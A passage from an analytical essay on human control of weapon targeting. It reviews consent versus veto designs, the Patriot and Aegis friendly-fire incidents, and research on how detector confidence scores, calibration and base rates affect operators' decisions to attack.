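Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep defaults, and these apply to a weapon operator to different degrees. Effort is the easiest to remove through design. With a single candidate, "approve" and "refuse" can each take one press. With several, the preselected candidate takes one press, but choosing another requires moving a cursor, perhaps while the drone is diving.

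An implied recommendation is harder to remove than an explicit one. If the cursor starts on a truck only because that truck is nearest the middle of the image, the operator may wrongly assume that the software has recommended it. Starting with nothing selected avoids this but requires one extra action.

The remaining reason is that people are reluctant to take responsibility for a change. They often feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause. This discourages attacking when the display requires approval, because the operator has to act, but encourages it under a veto, because the operator can let the countdown run and feel that the machine decided. Preselection and a veto can therefore have opposite effects on a reluctant operator, even though designers call both defaults.

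Recent work on AI writing tools suggests that being able to edit a suggestion protects people from its influence less than they think. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about writing with an AI assistant and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, the assistant suggested text that favoured one side of a question about social media. Writers felt in full control because they could edit anything, and they didn't notice the influence. But topics from the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for text that the writers had accepted directly.

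Part of the explanation is that suggestions arrived before people had finished thinking of their own ideas, so they judged the machine's ideas instead. A preselected target box also appears before the operator has chosen a target. The comparison is limited because an opinion about social media has no right answer, so the study has no equivalent of H or F. Suggestions were also added only if the writers accepted them, so the study did not test text that stays in place unless someone deletes it.

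### Experiments on consent and veto

Aviation researchers call it "management by consent" when automation acts only if the operator approves, and "management by exception" when it acts unless the operator vetoes. For *Automation management strategies* (2000), Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about the two. Pilots strongly preferred consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards the veto when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. In an attack on a ground target, time may be short, which would favour the veto, but the importance of the task would favour consent.

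The survey shows pilots' preferences, which may differ from what keeps them safe. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested consent in a simulator. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately.

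The pilots often missed the conflict and let the machine go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worse when the automation was at fault, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that pilots tend to look for signs that the machine is doing what they asked. For example, when a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent, and a pilot who checks only that the runway has changed won't notice that the limits are gone.

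A drone operator could make the same mistake by checking that the target box is on the right truck without noticing that the software has also added the car behind it to the attack. The experiment showed that consent can fail, but it didn't test whether a veto would work better or worse.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, compared manual control, consent and veto. Twelve people used all three to control one, two or four simulated drones in a target-finding task. The software's advice was always right for half the participants and right 95% of the time for the others, and none of them knew in advance which they had. Consent had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and veto.

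This experiment is the most relevant to a drone designer, but it is small. Only six people ever saw wrong advice, and only one piece of advice in 20 was wrong. The result is reasonable evidence that asking operators for approval need not slow them enough to ruin their performance, but weak evidence about how many wrong attacks each arrangement would let through.

In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied the veto more closely, with controllers, pilots and dispatchers working under the rules of an imagined future air traffic system in which controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Early on, the controllers had little evidence to justify stepping in, and by the time they had enough, they had little time left to fix the problem. An operator with a veto over a diving drone is in a similar position, because the picture of the target improves as the time left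 to stop the attack runs out.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The U.S. Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can be set to fire only when an operator authorises it (semi-automatic mode) or to fire unless an operator stops it (automatic mode). During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. U.S. units fired at 11 tracks in that war, and the other nine were enemy missiles, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on the system from the 1970s and led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns.

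Judging by the official accounts, at most one of these incidents supports a warning against letting a weapon fire by default, though people often cite the deaths that way.

#### The Tornado

On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched a missile.

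That description fits semi-automatic mode. It also agrees with *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Center for Security and Emerging Technology study, which reports that in some of the incidents a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. But the British summary does not name the mode. If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew had a minute to stop the launch and did not.

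The British inquiry found plenty of other causes:

- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, so they were broad enough to match a descending jet.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit may not have displayed.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
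- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

The inquiry also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

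#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. The standby switch then served as a consent step, although it was meant for something else.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, but its seeker detected a U.S. Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft.

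The officer either didn't know that "ready" now meant "fire" or forgot under pressure. Pilots have made similar errors. Olson describes an Airbus crew who meant to set a gentle glide path, but the autopilot was in a different mode, so their entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed short of the runway.

Central Command's summary gives another version. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. The agreement made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary does not mention an order that operators misunderstood. Both accounts could be largely right if Central Command counted the order to make the launchers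 ready as an order to fire, but the published versions don't show whether it did.

Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch, while Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. An operator who expects a reprimand for failing to intervene has less reason to feel that the machine is responsible.

#### Separating the causes

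| Possible cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by default | Doubtful, because the crew launched the missile | Central to Hawley's account, absent from Central Command's |
| Misclassification | Broad criteria matched a descending jet | A false missile track, or a jet mistaken for a missile |
| Poor information | No IFF reply, missing codes, weak communications | Reports from two batteries seemed to confirm each other |
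| Training | Crews had learned to trust the system and fire early | The same, and the officer may not have understood the mode |

Misclassification is the only cause that appears in every account of both incidents. Requiring consent instead of allowing a veto would not have changed the missile symbol seen by the crew that fired on the Tornado, the crew's training, or the lack of a signal from the aircraft's transponder. In Hawley's version of the F/A-18 incident, a real consent step would have given the officer the pause that the order was supposed to provide, but whether the officer would then have refused to fire is unknown.

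Hawley's 2007 report describes tests before the war in which Patriot had already misclassified tracks, and notes that this information did not reach operator training. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened crews' ability to follow everything else in the sky.

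The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles among about 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot also shot down two coalition aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements (18%) were wrong, although the losses amounted to only one in 20,500 flights. The share of wrong engagements was high because there were so few real missiles. It would have been much lower if the same software had faced hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft. The board said Patriot's "largely automatic" protocol was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to this war. It recommended more operator control, repairs to IFF and better sharing of data between air defence systems.

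### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis, the system aboard the USS Vincennes. The two systems have much the same range of modes, from manual identification to firing without human input, but the services use them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the normal mode for Patriot, while the Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track and warned them that IFF equipment fails.

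Aegis also lets crews switch on parts of the automation separately. A crew can let the software send IFF queries within one area while people still decide what each track is. For Patriot, the comparison lists a single automatic identification mode, and Hawley complains that its automatic engagement mode is mostly all or nothing. Separate switches let crews automate the reliable steps and keep human approval for the doubtful ones, but each extra mode is one more that an operator can forget.

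The study describes the Navy's approach as a bias towards the human. But under the 1991 Navy training manual that it quotes, sailors were to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF response. That is also a default, and it favours firing. Requiring human approval doesn't make a crew cautious if they are told to treat an aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility.

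In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting and narrowly missed another. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. The cruiser's screens showed the jets as "unknown" and the crew took them for cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The software had therefore not proposed "missile" for the crew to accept. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that investigators called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent".

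Investigators also blamed rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and the Navy later spent $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. These causes resemble those of the Patriot incidents, despite the Navy's different habits. The comparison can't show which service's approach is safer, because the two systems face different threats and it includes no count of correct and incorrect Aegis engagements to compare with Patriot's nine correct and two incorrect ones.

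### When there are only seconds to respond

The case for a veto is strongest against incoming missiles. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that in both Gulf wars the Patriot system successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators watched. In 2003 it engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

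Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts the need for a high level of automation when many missiles arrive together, because people approving each launch could not keep up. As an example of the opposite policy, he describes how the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, required its own specific authorisation for every shot after the F/A-18 incident. Getting authorisation often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

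Nine of the 11 tracks were missiles and two were friendly aircraft. By a rough calculation, firing at all 11 did less harm than holding fire at all 11, unless downing a friendly aircraft is more than 4.5 times as bad as leaving a missile unopposed. Most people would probably choose to fire if the missiles were heading for crowded bases, although nobody knows where each would have landed. Better identification might have stopped the two wrong launches without losing any of the nine correct ones, so the calculation doesn't justify every automatic launch.

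A veto window of a few seconds may also be too short to give the operator real control. If an operator needs 20 seconds to check a track and has only five, the weapon is in practice selecting its own targets. It may still be suitable for the task, but its designers shouldn't count the operator as a safeguard.

Little of this argument applies to attacks on ground targets. A parked truck doesn't usually kill anyone in the next few seconds, so an operator who holds fire loses an opportunity and perhaps a drone, whereas in missile defence the people under the missile can die. A launcher that is about to fire is a partial exception, but even then the operator may have minutes to decide. Wrong attacks on ground targets are also more likely to kill bystanders, so the ratio of the harm from a wrong attack to the harm from a lost target will often be well above the 4.5 or 9 used in the calculations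 here.

Ground targets are also harder to identify than ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile has a speed and path that few other objects share, and Patriot still made identification errors. Software that can't tell a soldier from a civilian has much less distinctive information to use. Restricting the veto to one class of target, such as tanks, would help only as far as the detector can recognise tanks. The Patriot batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles only, but the F/A-18 was still in danger because the software classified it as a ballistic missile.

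A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, but a drone operator can't abort an attack once the video link fails. If the countdown runs on the drone, an enemy who jams the signal removes the operator's veto, and the drone attacks whatever target it has selected. The designer can instead make the drone break off if it loses the signal, but then jamming stops every attack made under a veto, which is the problem lock-on was supposed to solve.

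## Showing how confident the machine is

An operator with only a few seconds can't check every target box equally well. A confidence score beside each box could show the operator which proposals to check most closely. If the software tends to give its mistakes low scores, operators can refuse more wrong proposals without refusing many right ones, which raises d′. But the scores can also make operators approve more wrong proposals if the software gives its mistakes high scores.

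### What a detector's score measures

A detector calculates a raw number for each class it knows, and a formula then converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1. One common formula is called softmax:

score for a class = e^(raw number for that class) ÷ sum of e^(raw number) over all classes

Suppose software trained to recognize only tanks, trucks and artillery is given an image of a tractor, and its raw numbers for the three classes are 4, 1 and 0. The score for "tank" is e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or about 94%. The three scores always add up to 100%, so the formula cannot assign any probability to the object being something else. Some detectors, including YOLOv8, score each class separately, so all the scores can be low. But they can still give a high score to a kind of object that was missing from the training pictures.

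*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists this ignorance of the possible identities among four problems that identification software must handle. The other three are imprecise evidence, doubt about which object the evidence belongs to, and conflict between sources. One remedy is Dempster–Shafer inference, which lets software leave some belief unassigned. *Uncertainties in complex dynamic environments* (Atoyan, Robert and Duquet, 2011) cites the argument that being undecided about a target can be far safer than deciding wrongly.

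Even for familiar objects, a network's score may not match the probability that it is right. Training rewards a network for giving the correct class a high score, and the network can keep raising its scores on the training pictures after it has stopped getting more accurate on new ones. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that modern networks tended to be overconfident.

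### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so that nine in ten of the proposals scored at 90% are correct. A designer can check this by grouping test proposals with similar scores and comparing those scores with the share of each group that was correct.

| Average score | Proposals | Share that are right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55% | 5 points |
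| 80% | 100 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 200 | 80% | 15 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of proposals, is (100 × 5 + 100 × 10 + 200 × 15) ÷ 400, or 11.25 points. Engineers call this the expected calibration error. It does not show that the largest gap here is among the highest scores, where an operator is least likely to check.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by a constant that the designer fits to labelled test images. With a constant of 2, the tractor's raw numbers become 2, 0.5 and 0, and its score for "tank" falls from 94% to 74%. The software still labels the tractor a tank, because dividing by a constant doesn't change which class has the highest number.

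Calibrated scores can also be useless for finding mistakes. If software is right 80% of the time and shows "80%" beside every proposal, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they are the same for right and wrong proposals. To raise d′, the scores have to differ between the two.

### When 90% means 50%

Calibration also depends on how common real targets are. Suppose a designer tests a tank detector on 100 tanks and 100 tractors, and the army then uses it in a farming area where tractors outnumber tanks nine to one. In both places, the detector gives a 90% score to 45% of the tanks and 5% of the tractors. Of the vehicles with that score, 90% are tanks in the test, but only half are tanks in the farming area.

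| | Test site | Farming area |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 100 | 20 |
| Tractors | 100 | 180 |
| Tanks that score 90% | 45 | 9 |
| Tractors that score 90% | 5 | 9 |
| Share of 90% scores that are right | 90% | 50% |

The general rule uses odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

correct odds = displayed odds × (odds of a real target here ÷ odds of a real target in the test)

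Suppose a machine is tested on vehicles half of which are tanks, then used in a farming area where only one in ten is. If a 90% score was accurate in the test, the same score in the farming area means a 50% chance that the vehicle is a tank. A 90% score is odds of 9 to 1, and because the odds of a tank in the test were even, those odds can be multiplied by the farming area's odds of 1 to 9, which gives even odds. If only one vehicle in 100 were a tank, the same score would mean about 8%.

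A designer can build this correction into the display, but only by estimating what share of the vehicles in an area are tanks. That share can change within hours if an armoured column withdraws and the farmers stay. A rule such as "attack anything above 90%" that was reasonable in the morning could therefore be reckless by the afternoon, even if the software and the operator haven't changed. The rule also assumes that tanks look the same to the detector in both places, and that tractors do too.

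### A score, a track record and a test history

Displays and experiments use the word "confidence" for different kinds of information.

| What the operator learns | Example | Does it differ between proposals? |
|---|---|---|
| How likely this proposal is to be right | "Tank, 90%" | Yes |
| How reliable the system is overall | "Right 80% of the time" | No |
| How thoroughly somebody tested the system | "Extensively tested" | No |

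Of these kinds of information, only a score for the individual object can show which box on the display is doubtful. Overall reliability helps an operator decide how far to rely on the system when the image is unclear, so it mostly affects c, the operator's general readiness to accept a target. A history of extensive testing doesn't show how accurate the system is, since the tests may have found that it works badly.

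### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

Canadian researchers studied overall reliability using simulated combat identification aids. Like the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment on aircraft, these aids send a query, in this case from a device on the soldier's rifle. If no reply comes back, the aid reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

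In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people decide whether to shoot, with and without a combat identification aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the experimenters told half of the participants what it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot (their decision criterion) more appropriately to the aid's reliability. This is the right response because a soldier has more reason to fire if "unknown" nearly always means an enemy than if it often means a friend.

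Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes related work at Canada's defence research agency, in which soldiers learned before the test how reliable an automatic target detector was and how likely it was to detect a soldier rather than a civilian. Justin Hollands told Motherboard that people who knew about the detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias. An operator who hears that a detector leans towards "soldier" could reasonably correct for that bias instead of following it, by becoming more doubtful when the detector marks a soldier.

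In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) put the reliability information on the display instead of in the briefing. They showed it as a pie chart or a random mesh, either combined with the target's identity or separate from it. People relied on the aid more appropriately when reliability and identity were combined, and their sensitivity (d′) was higher with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment, which used still scenes, the mesh's advantage in sensitivity appeared only at lower levels of reliability. The result suggests that the form of a display can affect sensitivity as well as response bias (c), even when the information is the same.

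### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues studied the effect of a test history. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft in an online survey. The course director had invited 529. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or under and had some university education.

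Participants decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. The last five were harder, and in some of them one of the three features was completely hidden.

In each round, participants first gave their own answer. Then they usually received advice from a teammate, which the survey described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In the "high-confidence" condition, the adviser had been extensively tested and trained for these conditions. In the "low-confidence" condition, the adviser was still being tested and trained. In roughly one round in nine, no advice arrived and participants could not revise their answer.

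| Share of trials in which participants switched | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (p < .001), which works out at about 88 switches rather than 48 in roughly 1,040 trials of each kind. The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions, but this may be limited to young, educated people, because the description did make a significant difference in the full public sample of 9,000 adults. The paper's summary tables also give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice those in the text (6.5% and 11.6%), and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why.

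The experimenters interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to expect more from a tested system, but in this experiment the expectation was wrong. The cadets were responding to the adviser's description, and the experimenters randomised whether the advice was correct regardless of that description. An adviser described as extensively tested was therefore right no more often than one described as still being tested.

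The extra switching could have made the cadets' answers less accurate. Cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice. If their first answers were as accurate in the main rounds, and the advice was right half the time, then about 77% of the advice that contradicted them was wrong. Switching would have helped only if they were quite selective about when to do it. Their first answers were probably less accurate under time pressure than in practice, which would make switching less harmful.

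#### How often they accepted wrong advice

To measure wrong acceptance, Kahn and colleagues looked at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

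These percentages are shares of all trials, including those with the opposite kind of advice, so they are not F and the reverse of H. A separate analysis used only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. In that analysis, cadets followed the wrong advice in 8.3% of trials (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), and the public in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

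The difference is large, but it may partly reflect how well people could do the task. The public got only 52% right in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, even if it turns out to be wrong. The adjustment for practice scores should reduce this problem, although five practice rounds measure ability only roughly. The cadets also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar, so we can't attribute the gap to military training alone.

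The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to trust, because the table seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. According to the paper, the analysis covers cases in which the AI contradicted that answer. But 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and if the AI advised them in 44% of those, as it did across the whole experiment, they received advice in about 519. The table lists 516 trials, although the AI should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of the rounds with advice. The public's figures match in the same way. A cadet who was right, received advice that agreed and kept the answer may therefore have been counted as rejecting correct advice. If so, the experiment doesn't show that people rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

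Kahn and colleagues don't report how often participants accepted the adviser's mistakes under each of its two descriptions, so the published results can't show whether calling a system extensively tested makes people accept more of its mistakes. The experiment also can't show the effect of a confidence score for an individual aircraft, because no participant saw one.

### A threat estimate above the target box

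Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested a separate estimate for each target. Their experiment extends the 2022 experiment in which soldiers in virtual reality used a camouflage pattern to decide whether an approaching figure was an enemy. Thirty-six active-duty soldiers took part, and the researchers analysed results from 29 after excluding those who were drowsy, unwell or performing very badly.

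Each soldier completed one block of trials with a plain target box and two with a threat estimate, from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy", above the box. The estimate filled a horizontal bar in one of these two blocks and some of ten dots in the other. It changed ten times a second, and became more accurate and less variable as the figure came closer. The movement was meant to convey uncertainty, because an unsure system's estimates would jump around.

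Gardony and colleagues expected the estimates to reduce errors, and the dots to work best, but found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. Soldiers misidentified 27% of figures in clear uniforms, compared with 6.6% in the 2022 experiment. They also took 3.3 seconds on average, down from 15.7, after the researchers added a points score and a small chance that a trial would end without warning.

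The estimates did affect how cautious the soldiers were about distant figures in clear uniforms. With only a box, 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" answers. With the dots, these error rates were 33% and 37%. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they couldn't see the target well, and so lost their usual reluctance to call someone an enemy. For figures that started closer, the soldiers remained reluctant with all three displays.

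If half of the figures were enemies, these error rates can be converted roughly into the usual measures:

| Distant figures, clear uniforms | Box only | Box and dots |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies called enemies (H) | 45% | 58% |
| Friends called enemies (F) | 10% | 29% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With the dots, soldiers recognised more enemies than with the box, but also mistook almost three times as many friends for enemies. Their d′, a measure of how well they told friends from enemies, was lower with the dots, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for wrong "enemy" answers is 6% to 34% with the box and 20% to 47% with the dots. The bar produced a similar pattern, but the paper's interval for one of its error rates doesn't contain the rate itself, so the results for the dots are more reliable.

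The paper doesn't separate trials in which the estimate pointed the right way from trials in which it misled. The soldiers may have followed wrong estimates, or the estimates may have made them more willing to say "enemy". Either way, the experiment is a reason not to assume that displaying uncertainty will make operators more careful.

### Confidence that changes during the task

The best evidence for showing confidence comes from pilots. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, returned to the problem of ice on the wings or tailplane. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that used a neural network to identify the problem. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its continually updated confidence.

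The pilots who saw updated confidence information had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The reversals suggest that the display helped them notice particular mistakes instead of making them more suspicious of the aid in general, although stalls are not a direct measure of d′.

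A drone operator could benefit from the same information before lock-on. A score that climbs steadily as the drone approaches is more reassuring than one that jumps between 40% and 90%, even if both read 85% at the moment of decision. After lock-on, the score helps only while the video link lasts.

### When scores raise wrong acceptance

The same kind of confidence display can help or harm. Suppose the software makes 100 proposals, ten of them wrong, and marks its confidence in each as "high" or "low". Suppose also that operators accept 95% of the "high" proposals and half of the "low" ones, whatever the image shows.

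| | No scores | Most mistakes score low | Most mistakes score high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proposals marked high / low | – | 80 / 10 | 80 / 10 |
| Wrong proposals marked high / low | – | 2 / 8 | 8 / 2 |
| Right proposals accepted (H) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong proposals accepted (F) | 75% | 59% | 86% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.61 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| Wrong objects attacked | 7.5 | 5.9 | 8.6 |

Operators lose nine valid targets in every column, so the confidence scores affect only the number of wrong attacks. When the software gives a wrong target a high score, operators make more wrong attacks than they would with no scores, because they have stopped using what they could see for themselves.

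This harm can occur even when the scores are calibrated. In the last column, 91% of the "high" proposals and 83% of the "low" ones are right, so showing "91%" and "83%" instead of the words would make the scores perfectly calibrated. The harm comes from operators reacting strongly to that small difference. A designer therefore needs to know whether the scores are accurate on average, how often the software's mistakes get high or low scores, and how operators respond to the scores.

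Operators may not notice the problem themselves, because even in the last column the "high" proposals are usually right. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues found that people had trouble detecting miscalibrated scores and relied on the AI less appropriately because of them. Telling people about the miscalibration helped them notice it, but they then rejected so much of the advice that their decisions didn't improve.

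Scores may also affect how sure operators are of their own judgements. In a later experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence, and that this could continue after the AI was no longer involved. Immediate feedback on whether each answer was right reduced the effect. Drone operators often can't get that feedback, because what the drone hit may never be established. When a commander asks an operator how sure they are, the answer may therefore reflect the detector's score rather than an independent judgement.

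Even good confidence scores help only if the operator can act on a low one. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that scores helped people judge when to trust an AI but did not make the joint decisions more accurate. They suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. When a detector gives a low score to a blurred shape under trees, the operator sees the same blurred shape. The useful response may be to fly closer, ask another unit or hold fire, but a display that offers only "approve" and "refuse" makes only holding fire easy.

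### Numbers, words, colours and hidden scores

*Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993) compared the main ways of showing a machine's confidence. Forty-five Air Force pilots and 45 students chose between three options in each of ten cockpit scenarios and six driving-route scenarios. Simulated software showed its confidence in each option as a percentage, a word ("high", "medium" or "low"), a thermometer-like bar, or a rank from 1 to 3. A control group saw no confidence ratings. Both pilots and students decided fastest when confidence was shown in words.

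The ranking of formats isn't settled, and speed is only part of what matters on a weapon. Atoyan and colleagues cite a study in which people took longer to absorb information in words than in numbers, though the words may have been more complex than those on a three-step scale. People also disagree about what a word such as "likely" means, so an operator and a commander could discuss a "likely" target with quite different odds in mind. A designer can reduce this confusion by defining each word as a range of odds, but the operator then has to remember the definitions.

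A number usually makes the detector's confidence look more precise than it is. In a study that Atoyan and colleagues review, U.S. Navy officers who assessed air threats preferred bars because they felt that numbers gave a false sense of accuracy. Their preference doesn't show that they made better decisions with bars. In the virtual-reality experiment with soldiers, the bar did not clearly improve accuracy.

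Some researchers have found that people reason better with frequencies, such as "9 out of 10", than with percentages. But in another study that Atoyan and colleagues cite, people identifying aircraft did better with probabilities, especially if they were experienced at the task. For targeting, a frequency could still make the base rate easier to see. "Of the last 20 boxes like this one, 10 were tanks" is harder to misread than "90%", but the display can only show it if someone has been able to check what was in those boxes.

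Endsley and Kiris describe an earlier experiment by Selcon, in which showing probabilities sped up decisions only when the probabilities clearly differed. When the probabilities were similar, people took longer than they did without them. An operator looking at two trucks marked 51% and 49% could lose several seconds over a negligible difference.

Colour is quick to read but reduces a continuous score to a few steps. If boxes turn green at 90%, an operator will see a large difference between 89% and 91% and none between 91% and 99%. Colours may also already mean friend or enemy, so a green box could suggest either a friendly vehicle or a confident detection. Showing confidence through transparency avoids this ambiguity. Bisantz, Cao and colleagues used transparency in a missile defence game where some approaching objects were harmless birds and planes (*Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations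 for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, 2011). On a drone's video image, however, fading the uncertain boxes would make the objects that most need checking the hardest to notice.

A confidence score beside a single class does not show the second most likely class. A prediction set can, and adding that class to the display would take one more word. Longer explanations are less practical during an attack. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026) argue in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* that explanations people read away from the task are poorly suited to time-critical work with headsets.

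The designer can also hide the scores. Every targeting display does this to some extent, because the detector draws a box only when a score passes a threshold, and the boxes for scores of 51% and 99% can look identical. Atoyan and colleagues cite research in which people took more risks when a display didn't show uncertainty. They recommend keeping operators aware of the uncertainty throughout the task, not just at the moment of decision.

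A compromise is to show the score only on request. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* describes two designs for a military map. One has a written label showing how uncertain each target's identity is, and the other has a dot that reveals details when the user hovers over it. The dot keeps the map clear, but requesting the details takes effort. In a simulated flight that Endsley and Kiris cite, pilots who had to request advice from the software performed worse overall, while those who received it automatically did better than pilots with no advice. An operator steering a drone towards a truck has no hand free to hover over a dot, and is most likely to skip the request when time is short.

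## Requiring the operator to redraw, adjust or justify

A designer can make a check compulsory so that operators can't skip it when time is short. Before lock-on becomes available, the operator might have to draw a new target box, adjust the proposed one or give a reason for the attack. The effect depends heavily on whether operators must do this extra work when they accept a proposal, when they reject one or in both cases.

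### Which answer takes more work

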